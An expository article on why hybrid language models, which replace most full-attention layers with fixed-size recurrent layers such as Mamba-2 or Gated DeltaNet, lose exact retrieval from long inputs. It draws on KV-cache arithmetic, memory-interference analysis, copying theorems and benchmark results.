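# Why language models that replace most attention layers can lose retrieval from long inputs, and which tasks show it

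## How hybrid models work and what retrieval from a long input means

A hybrid language model uses full attention, the core mechanism of most large language models since 2017, in some layers and a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. Full attention can look up any earlier piece of the input directly, but the computation it needs grows with the input's length. The other layers usually keep a running memory of fixed size instead. A hybrid therefore needs less computation to process a book-length input, but it may fail to retrieve a particular number, name or passage from the text, which a full-attention model does easily.

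Language models read text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has a sequence mixer, which brings information from other tokens into the vector at the current position, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. Hybrid models use different kinds of mixer in different layers but keep the rest of the design the same. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

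### Full attention and the KV cache

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. In one head, the vector $x_t$ of token $t$ gives rise to three new vectors through three learned matrices: a query $q_t = x_t W_Q$, a key $k_t = x_t W_K$ and a value $v_t = x_t W_V$. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value is the content filed under that label. The head compares the current query with the key of every token so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

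$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t k_i^\top / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t k_j^\top / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the exponential divided by its normalising sum is the softmax function. Because of the exponential, attention can put nearly all its weight on one token. If one key scores 15 points above 9,999 others that all score the same, its token receives about 99.7% of the weight, and the output is nearly equal to that token's value.

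The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model generates text, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. An input of 131,072 tokens, roughly a long novel, then fills 16 GiB, about as much memory as the model's own weights. If only 8 of the 32 layers kept full attention, the cache would shrink to 4 GiB.

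Llama-3-8B already uses grouped-query attention to save memory. Each layer has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one key-value head. Without this sharing, the same input would need 64 GiB. Sharing reduces the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the input.

The hardware must not only store the cache but also read all of it for each new token. Singh calculates that on long inputs these reads limit generation speed more than arithmetic does. Serving many users at once does not help much, because they can share the model's weights but each has a separate cache. Before generation starts, the model must also process the prompt, comparing each token's query with every earlier key, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

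One way to stop the cache from growing is to restrict which tokens a layer can attend to. Sliding-window attention covers a fixed number of the most recent tokens, and streaming attention covers those plus the first few tokens of the input. With either method, the layer can no longer retrieve information from the tokens it has dropped.

### Recurrent layers

Most of the hybrids at issue use a different replacement, which takes in every token but stores none of them separately. The idea is easiest to see by removing the exponential and the normalising sum from the attention formula. What remains is

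$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (q_t k_i^\top)\, v_i = q_t \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i^\top v_i$$

The sum on the right does not contain the query, so a layer can build it one token at a time and discard the individual keys and values. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this method. Each product $k_t^\top v_t$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that stores the value under its key, and the running total is the recurrent state $S_t$. If a query equals one stored key of length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, then $q_t S_t$ returns exactly the value stored under that key. Real keys may not always be so well separated.

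Plain addition of this kind never erases anything. Newer designs first change the old state and then write. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, cover a broad class of them with one pair of equations:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

The designs differ mainly in the matrix $A_t$, which the layer computes from the current token.

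- In Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, developed from an older family called state-space models, $A_t$ amounts to a single number between 0 and 1 per head, so the whole state fades at one rate.
- In gated linear attention, $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix, so each channel of the key fades at its own rate.
- In Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, $A_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t^\top k_t)$ and the new write becomes $\beta_t k_t^\top v_t$, so the layer fades the whole state by $\alpha_t$ and also removes some of what it had filed under the current key.

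In Gated DeltaNet's update, the product $k_t S_{t-1}$ is the value that the state currently returns for the key $k_t$. The update subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of this value and adds the same fraction of the new value. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Mamba-2 can weaken one entry only by weakening all of them.

Below, "recurrent layer" refers to any of these designs. Their state stays the same size however long the text becomes. For example, the models trained in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) have recurrent layers with eight heads, each with a 128 × 128 state. That makes 131,072 numbers per layer, or 256 KiB at 2 bytes each. The key-value cache of one Llama-3-8B attention layer exceeds that size after 64 tokens.

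Raschka's *kv cache calculations* counts recurrent layers as adding 0 bytes per token, so only a hybrid's attention layers add to the growing cache. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses full attention in 12 of its 48 layers and adds 24 KiB per token, while the smaller Qwen3 8B uses full attention in all 36 layers and adds 144 KiB. Having fewer attention layers explains only part of this difference, because the models also differ in the number and width of their key-value heads.

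### Training from scratch and conversion

Developers can build a hybrid model in two ways. The first is to fix the layout in advance and train the whole network from random weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Next. The second, called conversion, is to take a trained full-attention model, replace most of its attention layers, and train the result to imitate the original.

Conversion is attractive because it takes far less training than building a hybrid from scratch. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* that pretraining a competitive hybrid is out of reach for most academic groups. Their conversion method, HALO, needs 2.3 billion tokens of training text, less than 0.01% of the amount used to train the Qwen3 models that they convert. Earlier methods in their comparison needed between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens. They also acknowledge that converted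 hybrids typically perform worse than hybrids trained from scratch.

Pipelines vary in detail, but HALO shows the usual order of work:

1. For every attention layer the developers create a recurrent layer and copy the query, key, value and output weights into it. This makes a sensible starting point because both kinds of layer work with the same three vectors. Where attention heads share keys and values, Chen and colleagues give each recurrent head its own copy, since a layer without a KV cache saves no cache memory by sharing.
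2. They align each layer's output. Each recurrent layer receives the same input as the attention layer it may replace, and training reduces the mean squared difference between the two outputs. Everything else stays frozen.
3. They assemble the hybrid and distil the whole model. The hybrid learns to match the original's next-token probabilities, and the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. HALO spends 1 billion tokens on this step.
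4. They finetune the hybrid on longer texts at a lower learning rate, for another 1 billion tokens.

Between the second and third steps, HALO selects which layers keep full attention. Lan and colleagues follow nearly the same sequence, and the main difference is how they select those layers.

A hybrid trained from scratch can learn to do lookup in its few attention layers, more or less wherever the designers put them. A converted hybrid starts from a model that had attention in every layer and had already learned which layers do lookup. If the conversion replaces those layers, the hybrid loses that lookup mechanism, and later training has to rebuild it in other layers.

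### What counts as retrieval

Retrieval here means returning specific content that appears in the input, not fetching documents from an outside database. Much of the literature calls this "recall". Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues define recall as the ability to ground output in tokens seen earlier in the context (*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, 2024). In an example from Lindqvist and Orvieto, a text mentions that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, and the model must later say where the notebook is. The question supplies part of the stored association, Maya and the notebook, and the model must supply the rest.

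Summarising requires less exact recall than retrieval, because a summary draws on many parts of the text and needs few of them word for word. A model could lose half the names in a report and still summarise it acceptably, whereas half of a phone number is useless. Some tasks fall in between, such as passage retrieval from the LongBench benchmark. The model receives a summary and must identify which of many passages it describes, so it has to match by meaning and then return an exact label.

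A model may also answer correctly without using the input. For example, TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, includes the prompt "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". If David Bowie appeared often enough in its training data, a model can finish the sentence from its weights. To tell whether an answer came from the weights or the document, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced every occurrence of the right answer in the document with a random substitute, here "Syrup Check", and checked which answer the model gave.

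The full-attention model, which has 340 million parameters, answered 44.0% of the TriviaQA prompts correctly with the original documents. When the answers in the documents were swapped for substitutes, it gave the substitute in 16.4% of cases and the original answer in 13.4%, even though the original no longer appeared anywhere in the text. On FDA, which tests fact extraction from regulatory documents, the same model scored 52.7% before the swap and 52.0% after it, and it never gave the original answer. FDA scores therefore measure retrieval almost entirely, while TriviaQA scores partly measure what the model learned in training. The drop on TriviaQA probably overstates the role of that prior knowledge somewhat, because "Syrup Check" is a strange name for a singer and a model may fail to give it even after finding it.

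### The usual tests

In the needle test, the tester hides a short fact in long filler text and asks for it at the end. The fact is made up, so the model cannot answer from prior knowledge. In *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the needle is a sentence stating that the special magic number for some keyword is, say, 12345, and the filler consists of essays or a few dull sentences repeated many times. The model may have to retrieve a word, a 7-digit number or a 32-digit identifier. Harder variants add decoy needles with other keywords or require the model to retrieve several needles at once.

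RULER is a benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks with inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens long. Besides needle tests, it includes following chains of variable assignments, finding the most common words in a list (a stand-in for summarising) and answering questions about a document placed among irrelevant ones. An average RULER score therefore combines lookup with other skills. Nearly all of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested passed the plain needle test almost perfectly but still lost much of their overall score as inputs grew.

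Recall-heavy tasks use real documents. Three of them recur in work on recurrent layers:

- SWDE supplies the raw HTML of a web page about, for instance, a film, and asks for one attribute such as the running time.
- FDA does the same with documents about medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration.
- SQuAD completion supplies a passage and a statement about it with the end missing, which the model must complete from the passage.

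SWDE and FDA prompts tend to repeat the label that precedes the answer in the document ("director:", for example), so answering them is close to pure lookup. A SQuAD prompt may be worded differently from the passage, so finding the answer first requires understanding the prompt.

These documents are often short for long-context work. In the Gated DeltaNet experiments, Yang and colleagues cut the input for all three tasks to 2,000 tokens. A recurrent layer can do badly at that length for reasons that have little to do with distance, and a good score is weak evidence of performance at 100,000 tokens.

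## Why a fixed-size memory loses exact content

A fixed-size state can be too small to hold a text, and the clearest theorems on the subject rest on this limit. But at the lengths where recurrent models have failed, the state usually had more than enough capacity, and the difficulty was retrieving an individual item intact.

### The counting bound

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) compares full-attention models with a class of models that includes every recurrent layer described above. A model in this class has a finite set $\mathcal S$ of possible states. It starts in a fixed state, updates the state after each token by some rule, and chooses each output token from the state alone. The definition doesn't limit the number of weights or the computation per step, so the bound holds for any update rule.

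The task is copying. The model reads a start marker, a string of $L$ tokens and a copy marker, and must then write out the string without a single mistake. Each token is an independent, uniformly random choice from a vocabulary of $D$, so there are $D^L$ equally likely strings. The theorem bounds the share of strings on which the model fails:

$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|\mathcal S|}{D^L}$$

The proof is a counting argument. After the copy marker, the model's only inputs are its own outputs, so its state at the marker determines the whole answer. The model can therefore give at most $|\mathcal S|$ different answers, one for each possible state. Each answer is correct for exactly one string, so the model copies at most $|\mathcal S|$ of the $D^L$ strings correctly. If the state holds fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits, the model fails on more than half of the strings.

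By contrast, Jelassi and colleagues prove that for any $n$ there is a two-layer transformer, with width proportional to $n \log D$, that copies strings of any length from $2n$ to $D^n$. Its error is no larger than the probability that the string contains the same run of $n$ tokens twice. For random strings, this probability is below $L^2/D^n$. With $D = 26$ letters, $n = 8$ and strings of $L = 1{,}000$ letters, that is less than one failure in 200,000. Raising $n$ by one multiplies the maximum string length by $D$ but adds only a fixed amount to the width, so a small transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its width.

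The proof builds the transformer explicitly:

1. In the first layer, several heads each average the vectors of the last few tokens, with a different window length per head. If $h_t$ is the average over the last $t$ tokens, then $(t+1)h_{t+1} - t\,h_t$ is exactly the token $t$ places back. Each position can thus collect the $n$ tokens before it.
2. Each position uses those $n$ tokens as its key and its own token as its value. While the model writes the copy, its query is the last $n$ tokens it has written.
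3. In the second layer, one head compares the query with every key. The matching run scores highest, and since no run occurs twice, every other key scores lower by at least a fixed margin. Scaling up the scores makes softmax put nearly all its weight on the match, whose value is the next token to write.

The opening tokens of the copy need separate treatment, because too few tokens have been copied to form a full run. The construction also relies on Hard-ALiBi, a positional scheme that Jelassi and colleagues devised, which confines some heads to the most recent tokens. They assume unlimited numerical precision for simplicity, but note that very few bits would be enough.

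The counting argument also applies to the transformer. Its KV cache grows in proportion to $L$, which Jelassi and colleagues point out is close to the least memory any model needs to copy its input. The two theorems therefore compare a growing memory with a fixed-size one, rather than better and worse uses of the same memory.

### How much a state could hold

A recurrent layer with 32 heads, for example, each with a 128 × 128 state at 16 bits per number, holds 524,288 numbers, or about 8.4 million bits. A random token from a 50,000-word vocabulary carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so this one layer could in principle store about 537,000 random tokens. A whole model could hold even more real text, because real text is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, and a model has dozens of layers. Jelassi and colleagues similarly point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could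 hold at least 2,000 tokens. Limited storage capacity alone therefore cannot explain failures at a few thousand tokens.

The count is based on a state in which the model can set every bit freely, as in a file on a disk. But a recurrent layer can only add key-value products and read them back with one multiplication, which greatly reduces how much it can store and retrieve. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured roughly one retrievable association per 32 to 36 numbers of state, which would be about 15,000 associations for the layer above.

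### Interference between stored items

Suppose a layer has stored $N$ pairs by plain addition, so that $S = \sum_i k_i^\top v_i$, and now reads the state with the key of item $j$. If every key has length 1, the result is

$$k_j S = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_j k_i^\top)\, v_i$$

The memory returns the wanted value at full strength, plus every other value weighted by the overlap between its key and $k_j$. These extra terms are certain to vanish only if all the other keys are perpendicular to $k_j$, and a $d$-dimensional space can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular keys. With more than $d$ keys, what Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions" are inevitable.

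If the keys are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the overlap of any two averages zero, and its square averages $1/d$. If the values are also independent, average zero and have the same typical length, the cross terms cancel on average, and the noise has a power (mean squared length) of $(N-1)/d$ relative to the wanted value. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $d = 128$ this is 7.8, so the noise is about 2.8 times as long as the wanted value. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives essentially the same ratio, $N/d$, for normally distributed keys. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) also finds that such a memory's capacity is proportional to the key dimension.

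A noisy reading can still produce the right answer, because the model does not need the exact vector. It needs only to pick the right token from the vocabulary, and the noise spreads over all the dimensions of the value. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, work out the odds for a simplified, purely linear version of Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. With keys of dimension $d_k$, values of dimension $d_v$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance of recalling one of $N$ facts is

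$$P \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_k d_v}{N + d_k}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The large square root measures how far the right token's score stands above the noise. The term $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ is roughly the height that the luckiest wrong token reaches by chance. For a single head with a 128 × 128 state and a vocabulary of 50,000, the two formulas give:

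| Stored facts | Noise power relative to the value | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 15.6 | 3% |

Recall therefore declines gradually, with no sudden point where the state is full. Koren and colleagues found that trained linear models followed the predicted curve closely. The full, nonlinear Mamba also followed it after they fitted one constant.

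Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a number of bits at least proportional to $N \log V$ to recall reliably. At a fixed precision per number, the state their simplified Mamba needs grows at the same rate. Storage by addition therefore scales about as well as any fixed-size memory could, though it uses more bits than necessary by a constant factor. Judging by the figures for the 32-head layer, that factor is more than thirty.

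Interference in a trained model can be lower or higher than the assumption of random keys implies. The model may learn to give important items nearly perpendicular keys and to write very little to memory for filler, which reduces interference. It may also give similar keys to similar items, such as a hundred entries in one directory, which makes the overlaps larger than $1/d$ suggests.

### What decay and the delta rule change

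Noise grows without limit under plain addition, so most current designs fade the old state. If the layer multiplies its state by $\alpha$ at each token, an item written $m$ tokens ago is retrieved at $\alpha^m$ of its original strength. With $\alpha = 0.999$, the strength is 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and about 0.00005 after 10,000.

Decay also makes the noise level off as the text gets longer, which improves recall of recent tokens. With $d = 128$, the faded contributions of all earlier tokens add up to a noise power of about 3.9 relative to an item the layer has just written. For an item 1,000 tokens back, the figure is about 29, which is still lower than the 78 that plain addition gives after 10,000 tokens. An item 10,000 tokens back is effectively lost.

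Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet compute $\alpha$ from each token, so their memory need not fade at a constant rate. A trained model can keep $\alpha$ near 1 through filler and lower it sharply when the subject changes. But to keep an item at half strength for 10,000 tokens, $\alpha$ must average about 0.99993, and in Mamba-2 this also preserves the filler stored in the same head.

The correction step in Gated DeltaNet's update, known as the delta rule, prevents a different kind of waste. If a text states the same fact twice, plain addition stores the value at double strength. Under the delta rule, a fact that the layer has already stored exactly leaves the state unchanged, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains. The rule does not make room for more distinct items, however. Working through the update for an older key $k_i$ gives

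$$k_i S_t = k_i S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(k_i k_t^\top)\,(v_t - k_t S_{t-1})$$

Each write still disturbs every older item whose key overlaps with the new item's key. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) also concludes that key overlap alone determines interference, both with plain addition and with the delta rule. It proposes an update under which two items interfere only if both their keys and their values overlap.

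Needle tests by Yang and colleagues show both mechanisms in models with 1.3 billion parameters. The tests compared Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no decay.

| Test | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in natural text, 4,000 tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |

Repetitive filler produces much the same keys each time. The delta rule can store them with almost no effect on the rest of the memory, while Mamba-2's decay gradually erases the passkey. Natural text keeps adding new keys, which DeltaNet cannot clear. Gated DeltaNet, which combines the two mechanisms, does much better at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy also falls, to 29.6%, at 8,000 tokens of natural text.

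### Why softmax copes better

Full attention keeps every item separate, so nothing corrupts the stored values. It does have a problem of its own: softmax divides a fixed total weight among all tokens, and irrelevant ones dilute the target. If the target's score leads $n - 1$ equal competitors by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For attention to put half its weight on one target among 10,000 tokens, the target's score must exceed the others by $\ln 9{,}999 \approx 9.2$. Among 100,000 tokens, the lead must be 11.5. Making the input ten times longer therefore raises the required lead by only 2.3, whereas storing ten times as many items in an additive memory multiplies the noise power by ten. Jelassi and colleagues use a bound of the same form in their transformer proof to choose how far to scale up the scores.

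Zhong and colleagues compare attention with additive memory by treating softmax, without its normalising sum, as an additive memory with an exponential similarity measure. For normally distributed keys and the usual scaling, the relative noise is about $N / e^{2(\sqrt{d}-1)}$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $d = 128$, this is roughly one millionth, compared with 7.8 for the linear version. The calculation assumes that the query is identical to the stored key. Real queries match less exactly, and an attention head will also miss its target in a long text if it doesn't score the target nine or ten points above the other keys.

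### Why a question at the end is the hard case

Copying requires the whole text, but most retrieval tasks require only one item from it. If the question comes before the text, a small state is enough, because the layer can store the question, compare each token with it and keep what matches. If the question comes after the text, as in the needle test, the layer must already have stored every item that could be the answer.

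*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves this intuition for tasks with single-token answers, such as naming the token at position $i$ or the token that followed a given token. Transformers of constant size can solve these tasks, but a recurrent model whose state holds $o(n)$ bits cannot once the input length $n$ is large enough. Here $o(n)$ means that the number of bits divided by $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows.

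The proof splits the work between two people. The first has the text, runs the model over it and passes on only the final state. The second has the question and continues running the model from that state. The first person does not know the question, so the same state must work for every question. The second person could ask for position 1, return to the saved state, ask for position 2, and so on until they recover the whole text. A state that allows this must carry about as much information as the text. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning does not help, because everything it writes after the handover derives from the same state.

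Other tasks can also require lookup, even when they don't look like retrieval tasks. Wen and colleagues show that recurrent models with too little memory cannot decide whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree. They build each graph from a string of zeros and ones so that the graph is a tree exactly when two particular neighbouring digits differ. The last edge in the list identifies that pair, so the model reads all the other edges before it can tell which digits to compare.

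Wen and colleagues stress that none of this rules out retrieval by recurrent models. It makes the longest usable input proportional to the size of the state. For a state of millions of bits, that limit is as remote as the counting bound. Question order affects accuracy on much shorter inputs. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on strings of at most 30 tokens to find a short sequence in the string and output what followed it. When the sequence to look up came after the string, transformers lost little accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens, while recurrent models did poorly beyond the training length. When it came first, the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers.

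*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of input order with a task in which the model reads two sets of tokens and must name the element they share. A model that reads from left to right has to store the whole first set to check the second against it. The recurrent models tested did better when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states. If the model reads both sets twice, the memory it needs depends on the size of the smaller set, regardless of order, because the first reading determines what to look for in the second.

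This suggests a simple remedy, which is to put the document and the question into the prompt twice. Across 16 recurrent models and six tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points. Not all of that gain comes from easing the limits of a fixed-size state, because a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which has no such state, gained 10.0 points from the same repetition. A Mamba model trained on the same data gained 11.8. On FDA, a task close to pure lookup, Mamba gained 13.8 points and the transformer gained 5.5, though the transformer started at 83.7% and had less room to improve. On SWDE, the other extraction task, the transformer gained slightly more than Mamba.

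### Copying experiments with early recurrent models

Jelassi and colleagues acknowledged that a recurrent model may have enough memory for a text and still not learn to use it, so in addition to proving theorems, they trained models from scratch to copy random letters. The transformers and the Mamba model had about 160 million parameters each. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had 40 million because larger ones were hard to train. Mamba needed about ten times as many training examples as the transformers on strings of up to 30 letters, and about a hundred times as many on strings of up to 300. The LSTM did not learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters.

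In another experiment, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly and then had to copy longer ones. The recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while a transformer with Hard-ALiBi position encoding stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Other transformers declined more gradually than the recurrent models. The one with rotary position encoding, which is common in large language models, did much worse than those with simpler schemes.

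Mamba probably collapsed because it had learned from short strings a way of storing and reading letters that did not work on longer ones. Lack of space cannot explain the collapse, since a random string of 1,000 letters amounts to about 4,700 bits, and each of the model's 24 layers kept at least 32,768 numbers (1,024 channels with 32 each).

The researchers also tested whether the transformer copies by matching runs of tokens, as in their proof. They made one run of letters appear twice in each string, usually followed by a different letter each time. Accuracy held when the repeated run was up to four letters long and dropped when it was five or longer. This is consistent with the model finding its place by looking up roughly the last five letters.

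They then compared two existing families of language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, at sizes from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both had trained on the same collection of text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting the next token. The retrieval results went the other way:

- The models saw a passage of web text twice and had to write it a third time. The smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba.
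- When the words of the passage were in random order, both families did worse, and the largest Mamba scored zero on passages of 300 tokens.
- The models read a list of names and telephone numbers and then had to return the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba.
- On SQuAD questions, the 2.8-billion-parameter models were about equal for short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs grew. This comparison used samples of only 50 questions.

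Jelassi and colleagues attribute the effect of shuffling to compression, since disordered text takes up more of a fixed state. Shuffling also makes the next word harder to guess. In ordinary prose, a model can guess many words without having stored them, and a model with weak recall depends more on such guesses. Lack of space doesn't explain the telephone list results as well, because seventy ten-digit numbers come to about 2,300 bits, and even with the names added, the list would occupy a tiny fraction of Mamba's state.

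These results are for the original Mamba of 2023, which has no delta rule. Its successor, Mamba-2, already recalled more in tests by Arora and colleagues, where the largest version scored 68.7% on FDA with a normal prompt, against 54.3% for a Mamba of about the same size.

### What a single attention layer adds

Wen and colleagues also showed that adding one transformer layer to the end of a simple linear recurrent model lets it solve all of their lookup tasks at constant size and without intermediate reasoning. The added layer removes the limit because its attention compares the question directly with every earlier position. If this hybrid can write out intermediate steps, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time. The recurrent layers handle the local steps, and the attention layer retrieves what the next step needs from the text so far.

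These results concern what some setting of the weights can do. Wen and colleagues leave open whether training finds that setting, though it did in their small experiments. Mamba models with up to 2 million parameters got worse at the tree task as graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, even when they wrote out their reasoning. With one added attention layer, they performed about as well as transformers.

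Wen and colleagues ran their test on natural text with Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, and two models that other researchers had distilled from it, a pure Mamba and a hybrid with four attention layers. Each prompt contained two to eight Wikipedia paragraphs followed by a HotpotQA question that required two of the paragraphs to answer. Wen and colleagues kept only 350 questions that every model answered correctly from the two necessary paragraphs alone, so that all three models started from the same level.

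All three models lost accuracy as more irrelevant paragraphs were added in random order. The pure Mamba model lost the most, and the hybrid did significantly better. When the necessary paragraphs always came last, just before the question, all three models stayed stable, so prompt length alone did not cause the loss. If the memory simply added new material to what it already held, irrelevant paragraphs would add the same noise wherever they stood. The result therefore suggests that older material fades and is overwritten.

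Later theory gives a reason to keep recurrent layers alongside attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task in which a series of swaps rearranges a few pointers, and the model must return the value that one of them points to after the swaps. Recurrent layers can track the swaps and attention can fetch the value, so a hybrid can solve the task with the two kinds of layer in either order. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as theorists generally believe, neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent model can solve it.

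*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives a simpler example with two layers, in which a Mamba layer keeps the most recent number in the text, say 40, and an attention layer then copies the token 40 places back. The attention layer needs only a sliding window, which can be much shorter than the text unless the numbers are very large.

A single attention layer is also limited when one lookup depends on the result of another, for example when a model must find a person's employer in one list and then that employer's address in a second list. For lists with $n$ entries, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a model with recurrent layers around a single attention layer needs resources that grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. The known bound for one attention layer without recurrence is higher, $n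 \log n$, so the recurrent layers may help, but nobody has shown that $\sqrt{n}$ is enough. If the model can first write down the employer's name, one attention layer can do the two lookups separately, one after the other.

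## How well recurrent layers recall in practice

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) made recall a standard point of comparison between recurrent models and transformers. It identified recall as an important source of the performance gap between attention and the more efficient designs it studied, and introduced a synthetic test called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). In MQAR, the model reads a list of key-value pairs made of random tokens and must give the right value whenever a key from the list appears again. The same group's next paper presented Based (2024), a model that combines linear attention with a sliding window, and examined how recall depends on state size. A larger state can hold more pairs, but the hardware has to read and update it for every token, so better recall makes the model slower.

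Islam and Cong (2026), in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention*, ran MQAR with two-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens. On average, Mamba-2 recalled 91% of values from lists of 32 pairs and 49% from lists of 128, while a transformer stayed above 99%. Each Mamba-2 layer had a state of 2,048 numbers. At the rate Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, 32 to 36 numbers per association, one layer would hold about 60 pairs, so the longer lists strain its capacity. But Islam and Cong trained each model ten times from different random seeds, and Mamba-2's overall accuracy ranged from 14% to 87%. State size and data were the same in every run, so much of that spread must come from differences in training.

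### One-hop retrieval after a trillion tokens of training

Results from small models trained on random tokens may not hold for language models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent model from scratch at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens of web text. The recurrent models were Mamba-2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Each design also had a variant with Canon layers, which are short convolutions that mix each token with the three before it.

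The retrieval test consists of five sentences, each giving one person's birth year, followed by a question about the first person. Unrelated Wikipedia text separates the sentences, and its length is the only thing that varies. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. At 8 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
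| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% (with Canon layers) | at most 50.2% |

Smaller recurrent models did worse at 500 tokens, where the lowest score was 72.5%. At 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model of any size scored above 73.3%. Gated linear attention with Canon layers scored 71.4% at 3 billion parameters and 66.6% at 8 billion, so size alone did not reliably help. The smaller model had trained on sequences of 12,288 tokens and the larger one on 4,096, which may have offset the benefit of size.

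Standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense do not show this gap. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, Gated DeltaNet averaged 67.9 on 13 such tests and the transformer averaged 67.1. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, however, Gated DeltaNet found the birth year 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%. Plain needle tests also miss most of the gap. Every model scored at least 99.4% on them at 500 tokens, and two recurrent models trained on 4,096-token sequences scored 100% on the easiest version at 8,000 tokens. According to Allen-Zhu, this is because a sentence about a "special magic number" stands out from its surroundings, which gives the layer a strong signal to store it, whereas a birth year looks like ordinary text.

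The comparison is unusually well controlled. The models match in parameters, depth and training text, Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for each, and the three recurrent designs have states of equal size. The remaining differences mostly favour the recurrent models, which took two to three times as many optimisation steps on smaller batches. The table does not show that transformers without Canon layers do poorly on longer inputs. The 1.3-billion-parameter version scored only 39.8% at 4,000 tokens, where the full prompt can exceed its training length, and such transformers scored almost zero at 5,000 tokens. The best recurrent models beat them there.

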